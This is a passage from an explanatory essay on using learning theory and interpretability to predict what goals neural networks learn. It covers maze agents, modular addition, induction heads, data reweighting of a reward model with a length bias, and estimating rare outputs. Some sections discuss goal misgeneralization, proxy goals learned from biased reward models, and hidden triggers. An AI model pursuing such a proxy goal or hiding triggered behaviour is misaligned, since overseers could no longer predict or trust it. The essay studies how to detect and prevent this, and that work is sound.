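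Coarse-graining also can't be undone. A coarse-grained chain with coupling 0.66 could have come from a chain with uniform or alternating couplings, and a coarse description of a network likewise doesn't determine the weights that produced it. An interpreter still has the original network, so this matters less to them than to a forecaster who hopes to work back from a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss, to the circuits behind a goal.

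Finally, a concept such as deception may not correspond to any coarse variable. Magnetization is a simple average over atoms, but deception depends on what a model represents as true, what it says, and what the listener will conclude. A network might compute these differently in each context. Greenspan and colleagues don't require the concept to emerge by itself, so a researcher could choose a measure of deceptive behaviour as X and ask which features affect it. This is a sound reply, but the researcher must still define deception well enough to measure it, which is hard.

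### Relevant to what?

The choice of X matters even more for goals in general, because a detail can be irrelevant to the average loss and decisive in a new situation. Suppose a researcher simplifies the description of a mouse by dropping the features that distinguish "cheese" from "corner". Let Δ be the resulting error in the predicted return for a given maze. If no maze is more than r times as common in deployment as it was in training, then

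$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}|\Delta|\;\le\;r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}|\Delta| .$$

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 in 1,000 training mazes and in half of deployment mazes, r is about 500. An average error of 0.001 in training could then become 0.5 in deployment. If the cheese is never away from the corner in training, r is infinite and the training error gives no bound on the deployment error.

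A network can lose the same distinction by itself. As a rough illustration, treat the mouse as a very wide, lazy network that learns from correct answers, and suppose the mazes that separate the two goals are similar enough to form a single mode. If they make up a share α of the data, λ is about α, and with σ² = 1 the learned fraction becomes

$$\frac{\alpha n}{\alpha n+1},$$

where αn is simply the number of separating mazes the mouse has seen. Ten such mazes would teach it 91% of the difference and one would teach it half. With none, its behaviour in those mazes would depend on its random starting weights, while its training loss could be excellent.

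In practice, mice seem to need far more examples than this. With ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice needed about 10% of their mazes to be ones that separate the goals, which is presumably many more than ten mazes. The lazy theory leaves out how one learned feature can slow the learning of another, so its estimate is probably too low.

Physicists have met details that fade under coarse-graining and still can't be dropped. Near its critical temperature, the energy of a magnet with magnetization m is roughly

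$$F=-a\,m^2+u\,m^4 ,$$

and its lowest point is at m² = a/(2u). In more than four dimensions, u shrinks at every step, so it looks safe to set it to zero. But the predicted magnetization then becomes infinite. Physicists call u *dangerously irrelevant*. Greenspan and colleagues list features of this kind among the ways their own approach could fail, and stress the need to choose observables that would expose them.

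Mini and colleagues' mouse may be an example. They could redirect it by changing one of 32,768 activations, and a coarse-graining that ranked activations by how much they varied during training might well have discarded that one.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by defining relevance through the behaviour they care about. For the mouse, X could be the probability of heading for the cheese when it isn't in the corner. Greenspan and colleagues describe a tool from physics that could help. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel introduced it for magnets and similar systems. It takes a small region V, skips a buffer zone around it, and searches for a short summary H of the region that maximizes the mutual information I(H; E) with the distant environment E. Someone studying a network could let V be the network's activations and replace E with its behaviour in mazes where the cheese has moved.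 The summary would keep information that predicts this behaviour, even if that information hardly affects the training loss.

Another method measures *susceptibilities*, which are the responses of a network's components to a slight change in the mix of data. Garrett Baker and co-workers developed it on small language models. A component that responds strongly is relevant to that change, whatever its average importance. A designer could shift the mix slightly towards mazes with the cheese elsewhere and see which components react. However, the method covers only small shifts, and moving from a few such mazes to a majority is a large one. As a complement, the blog proposal suggests sorting the inputs into contexts and coarse-graining the weights separately in each. This could reveal a weight that takes part in different circuits in different contexts, whereas averaging over all inputs would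 blur the circuits together.

For any single maze with the cheese moved, watching the mouse is still easier than renormalizing its network. The coarse description would be useful if it came with a bound that held for a whole family of mazes, including many that nobody had tried. Someone would still have to think of the family, because a bound on how the mouse responds to moved cheese doesn't cover what it does when it first meets a yellow gem.

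Mini and colleagues' network would make a good first test because they have already found 11 channels in it that track the cheese. A researcher could coarse-grain the network in two ways, one that preserves its return in training mazes and one that preserves its choices when the cheese has moved, then count how many of those channels each version keeps. If the first version discarded many that the second kept, relevance to the loss would have proved a poor guide to relevance to the goal.

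## What has been achieved by combining the two kinds of theory?

Researchers have combined the two kinds of theory to explain how small networks develop a particular mechanism for addition, and to change which of two rules a network learns. Nobody has yet used the combination to predict an agent's goal. The closest results concern a classifier that could learn either of two rules and a model that scores other models' answers.

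### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 if there are 12 hours. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-workers reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and found that they represent each number as an angle, add the two angles and convert the sum back into a number. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The sum is 480°, which is the same position as 120°, or 4 o'clock.

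A network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and it can combine two angles with a standard identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and α + β. The right answer scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours, which score cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The gap widens when the network adds the scores from a second clock, on which each hour moves the hand 150° instead of 30°. The right answer then gets 2, its neighbours get 0 and the best wrong answers get 1. Each clock corresponds to a *frequency*, and the trained networks used several.

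This explains what the finished network does, but not why it learned those frequencies or in what order. Kunin and colleagues calculated the order for a network with two layers of weights and neurons that square their inputs. Squaring supplies the products in the identity, because (cos α + cos β)² contains the term 2 cos α cos β. In their version of the task, a fixed pattern of *p* values represents zero, and the same pattern shifted cyclically by *a* places represents the number *a*. The pattern is a sum of waves, and the wave at frequency *k* has strength *sₖ*.

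They applied their general procedure, in which dormant neurons turn towards whatever best reduces the remaining error. They proved that a dormant neuron reduces this error most when its weights form a wave at the pattern's strongest frequency. Once a group of neurons has learned that frequency, the frequency disappears from the error, and the remaining neurons turn towards the next strongest. Six neurons are enough to learn a frequency fully. Learning each frequency lowers the loss by sₖ²/p, and the shortest possible wait for neurons of a given size is proportional to 1/sₖ³.

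They tested this with p = 20 and strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, for which the formula gives drops in loss of 5, 1.25 and 0.31. The trained network did learn the strongest frequency first, and its 18 neurons divided into groups by frequency.

Theorists knew from reverse engineering that waves were the right way to describe the weights. Checkpoints could have revealed the order in which the network learns the frequencies in any one run, but the theory let them calculate that order from the input pattern before training. The calculation does not work for the usual version of the task, in which each number has its own separate input. That input pattern contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the formula gives no order, and the random starting weights presumably determine it.

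The addition network performs a computation and has no goal. Its training data also included all p² pairs of numbers, so there were no unfamiliar problems left to test it on. To draw conclusions about goals, theorists would need a similar calculation for a task in which two rules both fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs.

### Circuits that form in stages

*Induction heads* are another well-studied mechanism. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", an induction head helps a language model predict "cat" next. A head in an earlier layer records at each position what the previous word was. The induction head then finds a position where the previous word was "the" and copies the word there.

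*Developmental interpretability* studies how such structures form during training. Jesse Hoogland and co-workers used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a complexity measure from singular learning theory, to mark stages in the training of small transformers. But Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that such measurements alone cannot identify which computation has changed.

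*Susceptibilities* provide more detail. A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in response to a weak field. Physicists can measure it by switching on a field, or calculate it from how much the magnetization fluctuates without one. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this relationship between fluctuations and response to neural networks. A small increase in how often some piece of text appears in training takes the place of the field, and the response is a change in one component, such as an attention head.

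To avoid retraining the network, they make many small random changes to its weights, mostly where the loss stays low. The susceptibility of a component to a word in its context is

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\varphi,\;\ell-L\big],$$

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the chosen word and L is the average loss. Suppose four equally likely changes give φ = 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and ℓ − L = 1.0, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0. The covariance is 0.04, so χ = −0.04. After subtracting each component's average, the researchers take a negative value to mean that the component helps predict the word, and a positive one to mean that it works against the word.

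Researchers studied a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. They calculated each head's susceptibility to thousands of words and looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation. The strongest pattern, which broadly separated the ends of words from their beginnings, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others, so an analysis that kept only the strongest pattern would have missed the circuit. The same separation appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts.

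Here too, each approach supplied something the other lacked. The statistical method grouped the heads without anyone specifying a circuit, and the researchers recognized the group because an earlier study of the same model had identified those heads as its induction circuit. Results from the statistical method also partly agree with those from sparse autoencoders. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorted words into clusters by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million weights, and half the clusters matched autoencoder features from a related model with 70 million.

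### Choosing between two rules

If susceptibilities show how data affect a mechanism, researchers can also ask which data would produce a mechanism they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the relationship as

$$\Delta\mu=\chi\,\Delta h ,$$

where Δh lists changes to the training data and Δμ lists the resulting changes inside the network. They choose Δμ and solve for the smallest Δh that would produce it.

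They first tried this on the induction circuit. They retrained the 3-million-parameter transformer with different weights on the words most closely tied to the circuit, using four random starts for each setting. Giving these words no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the normal weight made the heads form sooner, and the models often ended up with three instead of the usual one or two.

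The next experiment comes closer to the problem of learned goals. A network had to decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so the network could get every example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The string "))((" distinguishes the two rules because only a network that counts would accept it.

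Both rules achieve zero loss, so the free-energy calculation favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used 30 trained networks to find examples that would make one rule more complex relative to the other. They then added similar examples and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. The table shows how accurately the networks classified strings on which the two rules disagree. A network that checks nesting would score 1, and one that counts would score 0.

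| Training data | Mean accuracy on distinguishing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

An "almost nested" string, such as "(())))", is valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, so both rules reject it. Adding such strings to the training data raised the LLC of nesting networks and barely changed the LLC of counting networks. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. As with changing the mouse's goal without ever moving the cheese out of the corner, this happened even though none of the added strings distinguished the two rules.

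The "almost equal" strings, which Wang and Murfet chose to make counting more complex, also had the intended effect. But the LLC unexpectedly fell for both kinds of network, and fell further for those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for a calculation that assumes small ones.

The theory also describes an ideal learner better than it describes real training. When two rules have equal loss, a Bayesian learner's odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n to the power δλ, where n is the number of examples and δλ is the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 10,000 to 1. But when networks were trained on the original data, most learned to count and some learned to check nesting. The calculation correctly predicted the direction of both shifts, but it does not predict the share of networks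 that learn each rule.

A bracket classifier follows a rule but doesn't pursue an outcome. Extending the method to goals looks feasible, because Elliott and colleagues have already defined the LLC for an agent's policy. Researchers could calculate how each training maze affects the LLC of two policies, one from a mouse that seeks the cheese and one from a mouse that seeks the corner. They could then train new mice on a different mix of mazes, all with the cheese in the corner, and see whether more of them learned to seek the cheese.

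### A reward model that prefers long answers

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. These models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, because the answers people preferred in the training data tend to be longer.

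The team measured the bias with a test in which the model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer is longer or more formatted in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer is in the hard pairs. They calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each kind of test pair, then reweighted the training pairs in a way intended to raise the loss on easy test pairs and lower it on hard ones. They retrained the model on the reweighted data with five random seeds.

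| Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The retrained model was no better overall at picking the right answer, but style influenced it much less. The gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17.

One bad side effect was that accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for safe requests that a model should answer. The team traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Under the new weights, these pairs had counted as examples of a bias towards length. Restoring the pairs' normal weight shrank the drop from 44 points to 13. A designer who discovers an unwanted goal could use this kind of tracing to find the training examples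 responsible.

The new weights also worked on related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, where accuracy on hard pairs rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. On a model from another family, it rose by only 2.8 points. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. A method that suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders needs no retraining, and its best reported gain was similar, at 13.2 points, though on a different model.

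The change to the training weights is also much larger than the small changes the theory assumes. About 5% of the training pairs got negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues say that the theory gives the direction of the change, and that they found by experiment that it works at this strength. They also chose the strength and the target partly using the benchmarks they report, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

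This is the closest any of this work comes to a goal. A language model trained on these scores is rewarded more for longer answers, so the reward model's bias could become the language model's proxy goal. But a reward model only scores answers and doesn't act. The missing step is to train language models with the original and corrected reward models, then compare what they pursue in unfamiliar situations.

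### Does the geometry match the mechanism?

All of this work assumes that the shape of the loss around a network's weights reflects its mechanisms. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this assumption in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used interventions to find a circuit for closing brackets, which contained 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and others). Then they measured, at 154 checkpoints, how sharply the model's predictions changed when each component's weights moved slightly.

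The median correlation between changes in this sharpness and changes in the component's importance was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own importance with the median importance of all components. Much of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model and is weak evidence about particular mechanisms.

They also counted how many directions in each component's weights the data constrain, which is closer to what the LLC measures. Changes in this count tracked changes in importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). They attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged. If goals develop in the same way, the LLC might show that a goal is forming but not that its influence on behaviour is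 growing.

At the final checkpoint, the components' ranking by an LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their importance on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit. They also found that the usual way of sampling nearby weights moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of sampling on their reward model and acknowledge that theory does not yet explain the sampling's accuracy well.

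### Averages without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit AI safety group, combines the two levels in another way. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from one network's actual weights and estimate its average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. Most theories of wide networks instead average over many possible sets of random weights.

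A single neuron shows how this can work. Suppose its input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is exactly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399 .$$

An average of 100 random samples would typically miss this value by about 0.06. In a network, the output of one layer becomes the input to the next and no longer follows an exact bell curve. The method therefore carries summary numbers called *cumulants* from layer to layer. These include the means, variances and covariances, as well as others that describe departures from a bell curve. In a network of width n, if the method keeps cumulants up to order K, the average squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ.

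At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The team also used the method to estimate the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. For events with a probability of around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would almost certainly not include such an event.

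That would help find behaviour that appears only after a rare cue, but so far the method works well only for random weights. Training gives the weights structure, and a hidden trigger would be part of that structure. Wu and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect this to require information about how training went. Very deep networks, narrow networks and inputs known only through examples also remain open problems.

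Researchers could choose an output whose average measures how often a network acts as if it had a particular goal. For mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, they could assign 1 if the mouse heads for the corner and 0 otherwise. The average over these mazes would be the probability that the mouse heads for the corner. A program generates the mazes, so researchers could describe their distribution exactly. They would still need a method that handles trained weights and many moves in sequence, and they would have to think of the corner as a possible goal beforehand.

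### How each side could help the other

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, and see this as one way fundamental theory could help make AI safer. Interpretability research finds phenomena for theorists to explain, such as the waves in modular addition. Theorists could use a theory of training to test assumptions that many interpretability methods depend on.

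One assumption is *linearity*, that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations. The clock fits this only in part, because each frequency needs both a cosine and a sine. The network therefore represents a number as a position on a circle, and someone looking for a single "size of the number" direction would miss it. Another assumption is *sparsity*, that only a few features matter at a time. Kunin and colleagues derive something similar, that each neuron settles on a single frequency, but only for small starting weights.

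*Locality* is the assumption that a few components account for a behaviour. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the effects of removing each one separately would suggest. *Compositionality* means that simple parts combine into larger computations, as the two kinds of head do in the induction circuit. The theory of Kunin and colleagues covers only networks with two layers of weights, so it can't yet explain how such parts develop across many layers.

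Theorists could derive the mechanism behind a learned goal, as they did for modular addition, if the mechanism were simple enough. The Sokoban network is a good candidate because researchers have found the weights that start paths at boxes and targets and extend them square by square. Theorists could try to calculate when those weights form during training, and how the result would change if the targets in training always appeared beside a wall.
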